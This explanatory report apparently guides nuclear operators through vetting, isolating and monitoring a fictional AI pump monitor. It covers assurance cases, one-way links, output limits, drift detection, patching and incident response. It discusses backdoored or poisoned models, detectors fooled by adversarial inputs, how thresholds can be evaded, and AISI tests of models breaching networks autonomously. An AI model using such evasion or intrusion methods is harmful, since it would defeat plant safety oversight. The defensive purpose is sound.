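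That reasoning is sound for a valve that a factory makes the same way for 20 years, but much weaker for a trained model. A vendor that retrained its model every six months could supply the second plant with weights that nobody had examined at the first, even if the product's name, purpose and design documents stayed the same. If the NRC adopts Appendix T, it could deal with this by treating a retrained model as a change from the reference plant. Its description of the software requirements mentions neither training data nor weights.

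Neither proposal is final. The NRC released a notice on 17 July extending the comment period on the security rule, and comments on the quality assurance proposal closed on 31 August. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) shows that, as of 1 September, the agency planned to publish the final security rule on 12 January 2027 and the final quality assurance rule on 26 February. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (Hale, 2026) reports that the first major change to reactor regulations under the order came in late October and dealt with evidence from government reactor projects. Anyone vetting a system in early 2027 should check which version of each rule is in force.

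### The British approach

British regulation leaves more of the method to the operator. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) approves each site's security plan and judges it against principles that include managing the supply chain and protecting computers. An operator that works through a list of controls must still be able to explain to ONR why they are enough for its own site.

ONR expects two kinds of evidence for computers in safety systems. The first, "production excellence", shows that the makers followed good practice at every stage. The second comes from people independent of the makers, who examine and test the finished product. This separation is useful for AI because it stops a vendor from offering a high test score in place of missing development records. The pump monitor is too minor to need all of this evidence, but its evidence of production excellence would be weak because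 nobody the plant deals with knows how the pretrained model was developed.

Britain is also extending its general cyber security law to suppliers. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would let regulators designate a company as a critical supplier if an incident there could seriously disrupt an essential service, even if nobody distrusts the company. It would also let ministers give directions to regulated organisations on grounds of national security, and only this second power is aimed at hostile threats.

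Nuclear sites have their own security regulations and are largely outside the law the bill would amend. The bill could still affect them indirectly because it covers large providers of outsourced computer services, some of which probably work for nuclear suppliers. US plants have no close equivalent. The NRC regulates the plant, which has to pass the NRC's requirements down to suppliers by contract.

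### A case for the pump monitor

An operator in Britain would present its evidence as a case, a set of claims with reasons to believe each one. The format is just as useful in the United States, where the NRC does not normally approve advisory monitors in advance but an inspector might ask about one years later. The fictional plant's case has four claims.

| Claim | Main evidence | Weakest point |
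|---|---|---|
| The pumps stay protected whatever the monitor does | Wiring drawings, and regular tests of the conventional alarms and cut-outs | Staff who stop inspecting pumps properly because they trust the monitor |
| The monitor can't reach critical equipment | Network tests, and the rule on recalibrating sensors | Later changes to the network |
| The installed files are the ones that passed the tests | Hashes, signatures and the release record | None, if staff protect the approved hashes |
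| The plant will hear about problems at its suppliers | The notice clause, and a log of notices received | The pretrained model's developer, who has promised nothing |

The plant does not claim that the model is free of tampering, because it has no evidence that would convince a sceptical inspector. It discloses that the pretrained model's training data is unknown, and explains that the first two claims would hold even if somebody had poisoned that data. An inspector can test those claims by examining the hardware and network connections, without having to evaluate the neural network.

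The first claim, as written, would no longer be true for the version that adjusts pump speed, because a bad instruction could interrupt the flow of feedwater. The plant would first have to evaluate the change under another NRC rule, 10 CFR 50.59, which lets plants modify their equipment without permission only within certain limits. For example, the change can cause no more than a minimal increase in how often accidents happen. Losing feedwater is an accident that plants analyse, so the evaluation would need an estimate of how often the model might cause it. The plant has no defensible estimate of how often deliberate tampering would lead to that, so it would probably have to ask the NRC for approval or leave the pump controller as it is.

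## Limiting what a compromised system can do

The first claim in the fictional plant's case is that the pumps stay protected whatever the monitor does. To make sure of this, the engineers assume that the receiving checks missed something and that an attacker now controls the model, its server or both. They then work out what the attacker could reach and try to reduce it.

### One-way links

The monitor uses readings from the historian, which collects them from the control network. In the simplest arrangement, the monitor's server logs in to the historian every minute and requests new readings. This requires a password and a standing connection, and an intruder who took over the server could use both. CISA and its partners recommend that the control side send the readings out instead, so that the AI system has no lasting access to the control side.

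If the plant sends data to the monitor, the monitor doesn't need a password to fetch it, but an ordinary network cable still carries traffic both ways. A one-way link, often called a data diode, physically removes the return path. It typically uses an optical fibre with only a transmitter at the sending end and only a receiver at the other, so no software on the monitor's server can send a command back through it. A firewall is weaker because it is a computer following rules that somebody can write wrongly or change.

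The drawback is that the receiver can't request a lost message again. If the link lost one message in 1,000, the monitor would miss about 526 of the 525,600 minutes in a year. But 200 readings take up little space, so the sender can transmit each message three times. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three copies is 0.001³, or one in a billion, which is about once in 1,900 years at one message a minute. A broken transmitter would lose all three copies, so the messages carry serial numbers and the monitor shows a warning when they stop arriving.

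A one-way link also limits where the alerts can appear. CISA and its partners would prefer staff to follow an AI system's performance on the operators' existing displays, but connecting the monitor to a control-room display could reopen a path back into the control system. The fictional plant gives the monitor its own screen in the maintenance office. This is less convenient, but the alerts are rarely urgent.

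The one-way link stops commands from travelling back to the control network, but it still lets false sensor readings through to the monitor. It also doesn't block other routes into the control network. Stuxnet probably reached Natanz on removable drives, so the plant keeps the drive that carries the monitor's updates away from all control equipment. An attacker can also succeed without any connection to the control network if a technician believes a false message and works on the wrong pump.

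### Limits outside the model

The version that adjusts pump speed needs a path to the pump controller, so a one-way link can't protect the controller from it. The controller has to limit what the model can do. Suppose that the conventional part of the controller calculates a feedwater flow f₀ and the model asks to change it by m. The controller then delivers

f = f₀ + max(−d, min(d, m))

where d is the largest change allowed. Whatever number the model produces, the flow stays within d of the conventional value.

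The three pumps together deliver 1,500 kilograms of water a second. If the limit d is 2 per cent of that, a model that asked for no flow at all would reduce the flow by only 30 kilograms a second. If the steam generators can lose 45 tonnes of water before the reactor's safety systems shut it down, and steam keeps leaving at the usual rate, a model with no limit could cause a shutdown in 30 seconds by stopping the flow. With the limit, it would take 25 minutes, and the conventional controller, which also measures the water level, would normally raise f₀ to compensate long before then. If it didn't, even a small persistent error would eventually shut the reactor down, so the system needs a way to correct the accumulated effect as well as a limit on each instruction.

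The limit is useful only if the AI server can't change d and the controller gets its measurements from sensors the AI system can't alter. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as an example of automation that worked as designed but became uncontrollable when it received unreliable input. A limit that relied on the same false reading as the model could fail when the model does.

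CISA and its partners also recommend setting thresholds at which a system returns to conventional or manual control. The fictional controller would use f₀ alone if the model's requests stopped for ten seconds, stayed at the limit for more than a minute, or relied on sensors that disagreed. The conventional calculation would run all the time so that it was ready to take over. Only a person could switch the AI back on.

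An attacker who knew the thresholds could keep the model just inside them. Returning to conventional control can also cause problems, because automation sometimes conceals a fault by compensating for it. If the model had been speeding up a worn pump to keep the flow steady, the flow would drop as soon as the model was disconnected. The controller should therefore display the size of the model's correction, so that operators can see if it is growing and investigate the cause.

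The bearing alarms, the automatic cut-outs that stop an overheating pump, and the reactor's safety systems back up these limits. To check that they don't depend on the monitor, the fictional plant switches off the monitor's server and tests every alarm and cut-out.

### The same model in many places

A common-cause failure happens when one cause disables several things that were meant to back each other up. Engineers often estimate the risk with a beta factor, β, the share of one item's failures that would also disable its twin. If each item fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is roughly

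P = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose each of two items has a probability of failure, p, of 1 per cent, and β is the share of failures that affect both. If they share no failures, β is 0 and both fail one time in 10,000. If a tenth of failures are shared, both fail about one time in 900. A second copy of a model protects the plant only against a broken server, because two copies of the same model file that receive the same readings will give practically the same answer. For any error in the weights, β is therefore 1 and both copies fail one time in 100, as often as a single copy would.

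A better backup works differently from the network it backs up. The pump-efficiency formula described earlier doesn't use the network's weights, but it would read the same historian, so false data there could make both wrong. A bearing alarm with its own thermometer would use neither the network's weights nor the historian. Lackner and Zarka mention that one AI system could look for anomalies in another, but point out that the plant would then have to establish that the second system is trustworthy too. If both came from the same base model, β might be well above 0, and nobody would know its value.

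The problem grows when many plants buy the same product. Ten 1,000-megawatt plants might all use the pump monitor, and each might give it a moderate ranking because the worst it expects is one damaged pump and some lost output. If a hidden flaw made all ten lose a third of their output on the same day, the grid would lose about 3,300 megawatts, a much bigger problem than any of the plants considered. An industry body or regulator that collected parts lists from many plants could see more easily than any single plant how widely they relied on one model.

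Common-cause failures are also a risk within one plant. If the monitor also covered the emergency pumps, a single backdoor could hide wear in both the main pumps and their backups. The fictional plant therefore still runs its emergency pumps in regular physical tests, whatever the monitor reports.

### Leaving the decision to people

Lackner and Zarka argue that in high-consequence settings such as nuclear facilities, humans must keep the authority to decide and remain responsible for what AI systems do. CISA and its partners likewise advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly because a problem can escalate before operators know about it. Human control makes it clear who is accountable, but it protects a plant from a tampered system only if people notice bad advice. Lackner and Zarka caution that an AI system can influence the person who decides.

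Some of the most relevant evidence comes from the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme based in Norway. *Experiments performed in Halden simulators* (Bye, 2020) describes a test of a computerised procedure system that checks whether the plant meets the condition for each step, then shows a green tick or a red cross. When researchers made the system give wrong results, the participants, who were not licensed operators, noticed the false crosses but missed the false ticks. A false tick resembles a false "pump healthy" message because both give people a reason to do nothing.

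In a follow-up at a nuclear plant's training simulator, the crew checked everything and did not show this weakness. The plant's written rules called for checking everything, and the crew had trained to do so. Bye gives no sample sizes or error rates, so the two tests can't show how often a trained crew would miss a false tick. But they suggest that the outcome depends on working habits as well as the display.

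*Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019) describes a Sandia National Laboratories experiment in which one crew of two operators faced simulated losses of reactor coolant. In four of these runs, the researchers made some displays falsely show normal conditions. The core had enough cooling every time. The operators sometimes remarked that the indicators looked wrong, and once joked that it could be a cyberattack. They said their job was to follow procedures and that diagnosis could wait until the plant was stable.

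The two licensed operators had 60 years of experience between them, according to Adams's (2019) slides on the same study, and the plant's automatic systems sometimes acted before they did. A single crew can't provide a useful error rate, and a real control room would have had more people to investigate the discrepancies. The experiment is better evidence for automatic protection and good procedures than for people's ability to spot false readings.

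Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the common worry that people perform worse when automation fails if it had been doing more of their work. They studied expert operators in a full-scope simulator, which models a whole plant, and found no such trade-off. This is encouraging, but automation that stops working is easier to notice than automation that somebody has altered to mislead operators.

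Error rates for people following wrong automated advice have to come from outside the nuclear industry. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9 per cent of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports a much higher rate. About 56 participants used an automated aid that recommended a manoeuvre to the left or right. They followed it in 56.6 per cent of the trials in which it was wrong and 75.3 per cent of those in which it was right, so they noticed some of its errors.

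These tasks are too different from each other, and from pump maintenance, to give a figure for a nuclear plant. But even a low rate would be worrying if an attacker could try repeatedly. If staff had a 4 per cent chance of following each false message, independently of the others, 20 false messages would have a 56 per cent chance of misleading them at least once. In practice, the staff would probably stop trusting the monitor well before the twentieth message, and might then ignore a true warning.

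*What is Human in Judgment?* measured how often people followed wrong advice, but not how often they missed a problem because the system hadn't mentioned it. The second kind of mistake matters more for a false "pump healthy" message. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies of aviation and monitoring tasks have found that automation can lead people to overlook problems it fails to flag.

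### What might help people notice

CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. The check should also be easy. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions for labelling data and were less likely to correct wrong ones if correcting them took extra effort or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Technicians at the fictional plant carry a thermometer and a vibration meter on every inspection round and write down the readings before looking at the monitor, so its message can't influence what they record.

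A separate checker may help if that person stays out of the work being checked. US control rooms have a shift technical advisor, who is supposed to give the crew independent advice. Bye reports that the advisor helped in some circumstances but did not generally improve crews' performance, possibly because the advisor joined in the crew's work and took on tasks from the supervisor. Advisors seemed to have a better overview when they watched by video from another room. Halden still planned to test this observation, but it suggests that the person who approves a pump repair shouldn't be on the team that requested it.

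Better explanations are a popular remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people who could see more of the aid's reasoning followed its wrong advice 60.6 per cent of the time, compared with 51.3 per cent for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. In contrast, *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) reports benefits from making automation's activities directly visible, based on three full-scope nuclear simulator studies with licensed crews. However, a compromised system could display false reasons as easily as false results.

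Adaptive automation changes how much work it does as conditions change. An NRC review found some evidence that it helped operators recognise failures and recover from them, but the research was limited. If compromised software controlled when to hand work back to people, it might do so at the worst moment or never.

CISA and its partners warn that people who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. They cite no experiment showing how much practice prevents this, but practice is easy to arrange when the system only gives advice. The fictional plant switches the monitor off for one week every quarter so that maintenance staff must assess the pumps without it. This can reveal any loss of skill before the monitor fails.

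### Two false messages

Suppose a backdoor in the monitor makes it report a worn pump as healthy and, on another day, a sound pump as about to fail. The table shows what happens to each false report as it passes through the plant's protections.

| Protection | False "pump healthy" | False "pump failing" |
|---|---|---|
| One-way link | No effect, because the harm comes from staff doing nothing | No effect, because a person carries out the advice |
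| Handheld readings | Reveal the wear, if technicians take them properly | Show a sound pump before anyone opens it |
| Conventional bearing alarm | Sounds once the bearing overheats, perhaps weeks after an honest warning would have come | Stays silent, which is a reason to doubt the message |
| Automatic cut-out | Stops the pump before the damage spreads | Doesn't act |
| Reactor safety systems | Shut the reactor down and start the emergency pumps if feedwater runs too low | Do the same if staff have taken too many pumps out of service |

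Most of the likely outcomes are expensive rather than dangerous. If staff believed the false "failing" message and ran the 1,000-megawatt plant at two-thirds power for three days while they opened the pump, the plant would lose about 24,000 megawatt-hours, worth $1.2 million at $50 per megawatt-hour. Staff might also damage the sound pump while reassembling it. A false "healthy" message would probably cost more, because the plant would have to repair a damaged pump at short notice.

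The two messages could do more harm together. If the monitor reported the worn pump as healthy and a sound one as failing, staff might shut down the sound pump and rely on the worn one. If the worn pump then failed, the plant could lose so much feedwater that the safety systems would shut the reactor down. The plant classifies this as a high impact, although the emergency pumps should keep the reactor cool. The plant therefore requires handheld readings from all three pumps before anyone takes one out of service based on the monitor's reports.

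The most serious outcomes occur when a false message weakens the plant's last protections. The plant's rule on recalibrating sensors guards against one such outcome. Another could occur if staff postponed a test of an emergency pump because the monitor falsely showed the pump as healthy. The harm might not appear until an accident with some other cause. The plant therefore never postpones such a test based on the monitor alone.

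### Reactors with fewer operators

Several of these protections depend on people, and some in the industry want reactors that need far fewer people. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* describes a presentation that Rian Bahran, a deputy assistant secretary at the US Department of Energy, gave at an IAEA symposium in December 2025. On one slide, he predicted less than 5 per cent "human intervention during normal operations".

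Heidy Khlaaf, head AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told 404 Media that this showed a concerted move away from human control. She called such a move unheard of in other safety-critical systems. Sofia Guerra, a nuclear safety specialist who attended, worried that small AI mistakes could cascade into serious accidents, or that people would lose the know-how to act when needed.

404 Media does not report what the 5 per cent measures. Conventional controllers already make many routine adjustments when a reactor runs steadily, so the change in normal operation could be smaller than it sounds. The disagreement matters more for abnormal conditions, when something has to take the operators' place.

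Small modular reactors are smaller than today's plants and largely factory-built, and proposals for them usually rely on physics for safety. *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* (2026), from the Swedish nuclear regulator SSM, explains that people often justify smaller crews by citing inherent safety features, passive safety and more automation. An inherent feature might be fuel whose chain reaction slows as it heats up. Passive systems use effects such as gravity or the natural rise of warm water to cool the reactor without pumps.

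This argument is strong where it applies, because tampered software can't change gravity, and the experiments on wrong advice give little reason to think human attention is a better barrier. However, SSM says there are no reliable data on these reactors yet. Some passive systems also need a valve to open before they can work, so anyone vetting such a design should check that the AI system can't hold the valve shut. At the PUR-1 research reactor, the learned model couldn't block the safety systems, because they could always override it.

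People may also be most useful in situations that the designers didn't foresee. In one Halden study, teams rated higher for reasoning together diagnosed a complex accident faster, with a correlation of −0.60 between rating and diagnosis time. In a standard version of the accident, the correlation was practically zero. A small crew that hardly ever intervened would get little practice for the complex cases, which supports Guerra's concern about know-how. Regular simulator training could make up for some of this, but it would reduce the savings from having fewer operators.

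The fictional plant has a large, older reactor that needs pumps to remove heat even after shutdown, so its managers couldn't cite the passive cooling of a small reactor to justify letting the model run the feedwater pumps unattended.

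## Monitoring, updating and responding to incidents

The protections around the pump monitor limit the harm it can do, but a compromised model could run for years before anyone noticed. Staff need records of the monitor's inputs and outputs to detect tampering. They can't recreate most of these records after an incident, so the plant starts logging the day it switches the monitor on.

### What to record from the first day

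CISA and its partners recommend logging all of an AI system's operating data, including timestamps, inputs and outputs. The fictional plant keeps six kinds of record.

| Record | What the plant keeps | What investigators can check later |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | All 200 readings each minute, before and after the wrapper code rescales them | Whether the model received what the sensors measured |
| Outputs | Every estimate and alert, including "healthy" results | When the monitor's behaviour changed |
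| Model version and hash | A fresh hash of the model file in use, every day | Whether anyone replaced or edited the file |
| Configuration | Full copies of the settings, wrapper and list of libraries | Whether a normal value or an alert margin changed |
| Network connections | Every connection, failed attempt, login and portable drive | Who or what reached the server |
| Staff decisions | Work orders, recalibrations and postponed jobs that cite the monitor | Which decisions to re-examine |

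A full record of the inputs takes up too little storage to justify keeping less. At four bytes a reading, 200 inputs recorded once a minute take up about 420 megabytes a year (200 × 4 × 525,600 bytes). Keeping both the original and rescaled values takes less than a gigabyte a year.

An intruder who controlled the monitor's server could edit any log stored there, so the server sends its records through a second one-way link to a computer that accepts new entries but blocks changes to old ones. The intruder could still make the server send false entries, including the hash that the plant expects. To catch this, staff start the server from a clean drive and calculate the hash themselves during the week each quarter when the monitor is off.

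CISA and its partners also advise logging the AI system under its own identity, separate from those of people and ordinary machines. Otherwise, an investigator might not be able to tell whether a repair request came from a technician or the AI system.

The network log is probably the best place to spot an intruder because the monitor needs so few connections. The monitor receives readings, sends results to one screen and sends out its log, so staff can treat any other connection as suspicious. *Threats & Risks to the United Kingdom's Civil Nuclear Sector* (Benjamin and Hoff, 2025), which the security company Dragos wrote at ONR's request, recommends monitoring traffic between office and control networks. It also warns of undisclosed maintenance connections and of radio modems inside components. A radio link wouldn't appear in the plant's network log, so staff have to look for modems when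 they inspect the server.

### Drift, a failing sensor or tampering

Suppose the monitor's temperature estimates for one pump bearing no longer match its thermometer's readings. The pump may have changed since training, the thermometer may be failing, or somebody may have tampered with the model or the readings. The plant has four ways to watch for such problems, which differ in how well they distinguish these causes.

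**Statistical process control** comes from factories, where inspectors chart a measurement and investigate when it leaves its usual range. CISA and its partners suggest using it to find outliers in a maintenance system's predictions. The fictional plant charts the error e, the measured bearing temperature minus the estimate. During the monitor's first eight weeks, while technicians checked the pumps by hand, the errors averaged zero with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The plant therefore sets limits at plus and minus 3 degrees, which is three standard deviations.

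A steady shift of 1 degree would usually stay inside those limits, so the plant also charts a running average s that gives recent errors more weight:

sₜ = 0.05eₜ + 0.95sₜ₋₁

If the errors are independent from minute to minute, this average has a standard deviation of 0.16 degrees, and its limits are about plus and minus 0.48 degrees. After a 1-degree shift, the average would typically cross a limit in 13 minutes. Real errors tend to persist, so the plant would need wider limits and more time to detect the shift.

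The charts show that something has changed but can't identify the cause. A sudden jump in one channel suggests a sensor problem, and a slow shift across all three pumps suggests drift, but an attacker could imitate either pattern. Charting only the alerts would be worse, because a backdoor that hides wear would suppress them. If the monitor normally raised six alerts a year at random times, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of raising none for six months, so it would take about half a year without alerts to justify suspicion.

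The best way to identify a failing sensor is to compare its readings with what physics predicts or with a duplicate sensor. If two thermometers on the same bearing disagree, a technician can use a third, handheld one to find out which is wrong. If all three agree with each other but not with the model, the model is more likely to be the problem. These comparisons can't show whether the model has drifted or somebody has altered it. They also can't show whether a faulty thermometer is worn out or sabotaged, so someone has to remove and examine it.

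Replaying a sealed test set distinguishes drift from tampering after acceptance. Once a month, staff feed the monitor the same recorded readings and compare its estimates with those it gave at acceptance. The inputs and weights are fixed, so neither drift nor a failing sensor can change the estimates. If an estimate differs by more than 0.1 degrees, something in the model, settings, software or hardware has changed. Staff keep the recordings offline, where neither the vendor nor an intruder on the server can read them.

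Even if the replay result is unchanged, the model could have been altered in a way that affects only other readings, although the daily hash would probably reveal an altered file. A backdoor present on delivery would pass every replay because the plant would be comparing the compromised model with itself.

**A second AI as monitor** could look for combinations of changes that engineers had not thought to chart. It would need labelled examples of both tampering and drift to tell them apart, and nobody has a set of tampering examples from pump monitors. Without them, it could at best report that the situation looked unfamiliar. NRC staff have published research on using machine learning to help analyse cyber security events, and are still studying its benefits and risks.

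Attackers can also mislead a detector. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems*, Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2020) tested this with data from a scaled-down electricity network. They trained detectors to distinguish attacks from harmless activity, including natural events such as short circuits. The two best scored 0.93 and 0.87 on a 0-to-1 scale that reflects both missed attacks and false alarms. When they made small, calculated changes to the data, the detectors' performance fell by 16 and 20 percentage points. Training on some of the altered examples improved it again.

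The experiment is fairly old, and its attackers had the detectors' training data. It used recorded data and detectors simpler than a deep network, so the percentages don't apply to a pump monitor. The general weakness probably still applies, since a second model can have its own blind spots. About 71 per cent of the data points in the experiment came from attacks, whereas a real plant might go for decades without one, so a detector that scores well on such data could still overwhelm the plant's staff with false alarms.

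These methods work best together. Suppose the model's temperature estimates for one bearing have been 3 degrees too low since March. The hash and the replay match, which makes later tampering unlikely. Two thermometers and a handheld reading agree, which rules out a failing sensor. The maintenance log shows that technicians changed the lubricant in late February. The cause is most likely drift, and the remedy is to retrain the model. Without the lubricant change or some other physical cause, the plant shouldn't conclude that the model has drifted, because a flaw present on delivery could produce the same results.

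### 526 false alarms a year

Suppose a program checks the monitor once a minute and wrongly reports a problem 0.1 per cent of the time. That sounds accurate, but there are 525,600 minutes in a year, so it would raise about 526 false alarms, or ten a week. If there is one real event a year and the program has a 90 per cent chance of detecting it, the share of alarms that are real is

0.9 / (0.9 + 525.6) ≈ 1 in 585

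Staff who had investigated 300 false alarms since January would probably not examine the next one carefully, so CISA and its partners advise operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives.

A persistence rule sounds an alarm only after several bad checks in a row. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would happen by chance about once in 1,900 years, and the problem would be solved. But whatever causes a false alarm, such as an unusual load, often lasts for more than a minute. If r is the chance that a false alarm continues into the next minute, the expected number of false alarms a year is

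F = Nα(1 − r)rᵏ⁻¹

where N is the number of checks a year, α is the false-alarm rate and k is the number of bad checks in a row that the rule requires. The table assumes that r is 0.9, so the 526 false alarms come in about 53 bunches. It also assumes that a real problem lasts for days, so waiting half an hour doesn't miss it. In the last row, a technician takes a handheld reading, which wrongly supports 2 per cent of false alarms and confirms 95 per cent of real ones.

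| Rule | False alarms a year | Share that are real | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every bad minute | 526 | 1 in 585 | None |
| Count each bunch once | 53 | 1 in 59 | None |
| Three minutes in a row | 43 | 1 in 48 | 2 minutes |
| Thirty minutes in a row | 2.5 | About 1 in 4 | 29 minutes |
| Three minutes in a row, then a handheld reading | 0.9 | About 1 in 2 | Perhaps half an hour |

Independent confirmation helps most, and the persistence rule makes it practical by reducing the technician's trips to fewer than one a week. Tampering is presumably much rarer than one event a year, but even if it happened only once in ten years, about 1 in 11 confirmed alarms would be real, which is enough to justify a proper investigation of each one.

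Half an hour is an acceptable delay for the advisory monitor, but far too long for the version that adjusts pump speed, which could force a shutdown in 30 seconds if it had no limits. That version has to rely on the fixed limits in the pump controller, because no alarm rule is fast enough while also producing few enough false alarms. An attacker who knew the three-minute rule could falsify readings for two minutes at a time without triggering the alarm, so the plant keeps the rule confidential and reviews the shorter bunches once a month.

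### Every update is a new delivery

The fictional plant repeats the receiving checks after every update, retraining or changed setting. Two people sign the release, one who understands pumps and one who understands computer security. The vendor can recommend an update but has no way to install it.

CISA and its partners recommend continually refining models with new plant data. This reduces drift, but gradually falsified readings could also enter the model this way. An engineer therefore approves the new data before the plant sends it to the vendor, and leaves out data from any period that staff are still investigating.

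The new version then runs beside the old one for four weeks on the same live readings, while staff act only on the old version's alerts. This gives 40,320 pairs of estimates for each bearing. Engineers review the largest differences first and ask the vendor to explain them. The receiving test with simulated wear is still needed because it's possible that no bearing will wear out during the four weeks.

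Comparing each version only with the one before it would miss a slow change. If every update raised the estimated temperature of a bearing by 0.4 degrees, each might pass as a normal adjustment. After 20 updates, or ten years, the estimate would be 8 degrees higher. That is the full alert margin, so the bearing would have to run 8 degrees hotter than before to trigger an alert. The plant therefore also compares every new version with the first one it accepted, and looks for a physical reason if the estimates have changed.

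If the new version causes trouble, staff go back to the old one. They need its wrapper, settings and libraries as well as its weights, because nobody has tested the old model with new settings. They practise the rollback on the isolated server before each installation. Rollback isn't always safe, because the old version may contain the flaw that the update fixed, or may have been drifting badly, which could be why the vendor retrained it.

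### Patching fast and requalifying slowly

These checks take at least six weeks, and the plant may have much less time to fix a security flaw. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 software flaws published in 2026 by 13 November. Another count found 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people using AI to search for flaws. Linux, which may well run the monitor's server, received more than a thousand fixes to its core in one month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

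VulnCheck estimates that attackers use only about 1.4 per cent of these flaws. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers counted 141 flaws exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's percentage implies about 1,400, so VulnCheck and Google evidently count exploitation differently. Google's researchers also think that attackers may be using AI to compare software before and after a patch and work out what the patch fixed. If so, an unpatched plant is in more danger after a fix comes out than before.

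In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provided another reason to move quickly. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help and although nobody had planted a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. In an earlier test that more closely resembled a power plant, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

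In the company-network test, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Nobody was defending the network, so the results can't show whether a team watching its logs would have stopped the models. The simulated network resembles the vendor's offices more than the plant's control network. An intruder in those offices could tamper with the next update, so the results are a reason to examine updates more carefully as well as to patch faster.

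The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). In November it had reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). A plant with a backlog of patches might therefore do better to fix old, well-known flaws before installing the latest ones.

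Patching can also break things. On 17 November 2026 the US National Security Agency's classified internal network began to fail. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the outage to maintenance on PHP, a common programming language. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reported that the agency closed its campus to most employees that evening and staggered their arrival the next day. *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) linked the outage to patching and reported on 20 November that it seemed to be over. One outage can't show how often patches fail, but this one happened at an agency with more computer expertise than most organisations.

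Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of the year's flaws affect software in the pump monitor. At VulnCheck's rate, attackers would exploit an average of 0.7 of them worldwide. If each patch had a 1 per cent chance of breaking the monitor, installing all 50 would have about a 40 per cent chance of breaking it at least once. Installing none would leave the monitor vulnerable to any of the 50 flaws that attackers did exploit.

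The fictional plant deals with this by separating software patches from changes to the model. A patch to a library doesn't change the weights, so the estimates should stay the same apart from rounding. Staff can check this by replaying the recorded readings through the patched system, which takes a day instead of six weeks. A retrained model is supposed to give different estimates, so staff can't use this shorter check on it. If the vendor combines a patch and a retrained model in one update, the plant asks for them separately.

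Staff also ask whether an attacker could reach the flaw. The monitor has no internet connection, so they can usually leave a flaw in a library's web functions until the next six-monthly update. They have to fix a flaw in the code that reads incoming sensor data sooner, because false readings could reach it through the one-way link. If a flaw is serious and no patch is ready, the plant can switch the monitor off within minutes, because the conventional alarms protect the pumps without it.

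### When staff suspect tampering

CISA and its partners advise operators to add AI systems to their existing incident plans, including how to bypass or replace one that fails. At the fictional plant, any shift supervisor can order the first two steps below without waiting for proof. Disconnecting an advisory monitor does little harm, so a false alarm is acceptable.

1. Isolate. Staff unplug the monitor's network cables and quarantine any drives that have been in the server. They leave the server switched on, because modern malware may exist only in its memory, as Benjamin and Hoff point out, and would vanish with the power.
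2. Fall back. Staff mark the monitor's screen as out of service, rely on the conventional alarms and take handheld readings every shift. They also go through every repair, recalibration and postponed job that cited the monitor since the last date on which they can show it was sound. Unplugging the monitor doesn't correct a sensor that a technician has already set wrongly.
3. Preserve evidence. A specialist copies the server's memory first, then its drives, logs and the original update. Two people record the hashes of the copies and lock up the originals. Nobody retrains, reinstalls or "cleans" anything yet, because this could destroy the only sample of the altered model.
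4. Notify the regulator and the supplier. The plant's licensing staff work out which reporting procedure applies, depending on the functions affected. They tell the NRC even if no rule requires it. To reach the vendor, they phone a number from the contract, since an intruder might be reading the vendor's email. They keep their own copy of everything they hand over because the vendor has an interest in the outcome.
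5. Warn plants with the same model. The warning gives the version, the hash, the symptoms and how sure the plant is, but leaves out details of its network. Other plants can then compare hashes within minutes.
6. Restore the monitor from a trusted copy, once investigators know how the tampering happened.

Delaying the fifth step until a plant is certain is risky because, as Benjamin and Hoff explain, control systems at different sites have become more alike, so attackers can reuse at one site what they learned at another. They recommend sharing warnings through trusted groups, such as the partnership that the NCSC runs in Britain. A false warning might leave ten plants without an advisory monitor for a few days, which is a small loss compared with ten damaged pumps.

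### Finding a copy to trust

Benjamin and Hoff recommend encrypted, offline backups and regular tests of restoring from them. Which copy the plant should restore depends on where the tampering happened. If somebody altered the monitor after installation, these tested backups are enough. But if the flaw was present on delivery, every backup contains it too, and a matching hash shows only that the backup is the same as the delivered version.

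| Where the tampering happened | What to restore | Why the plant can trust it |
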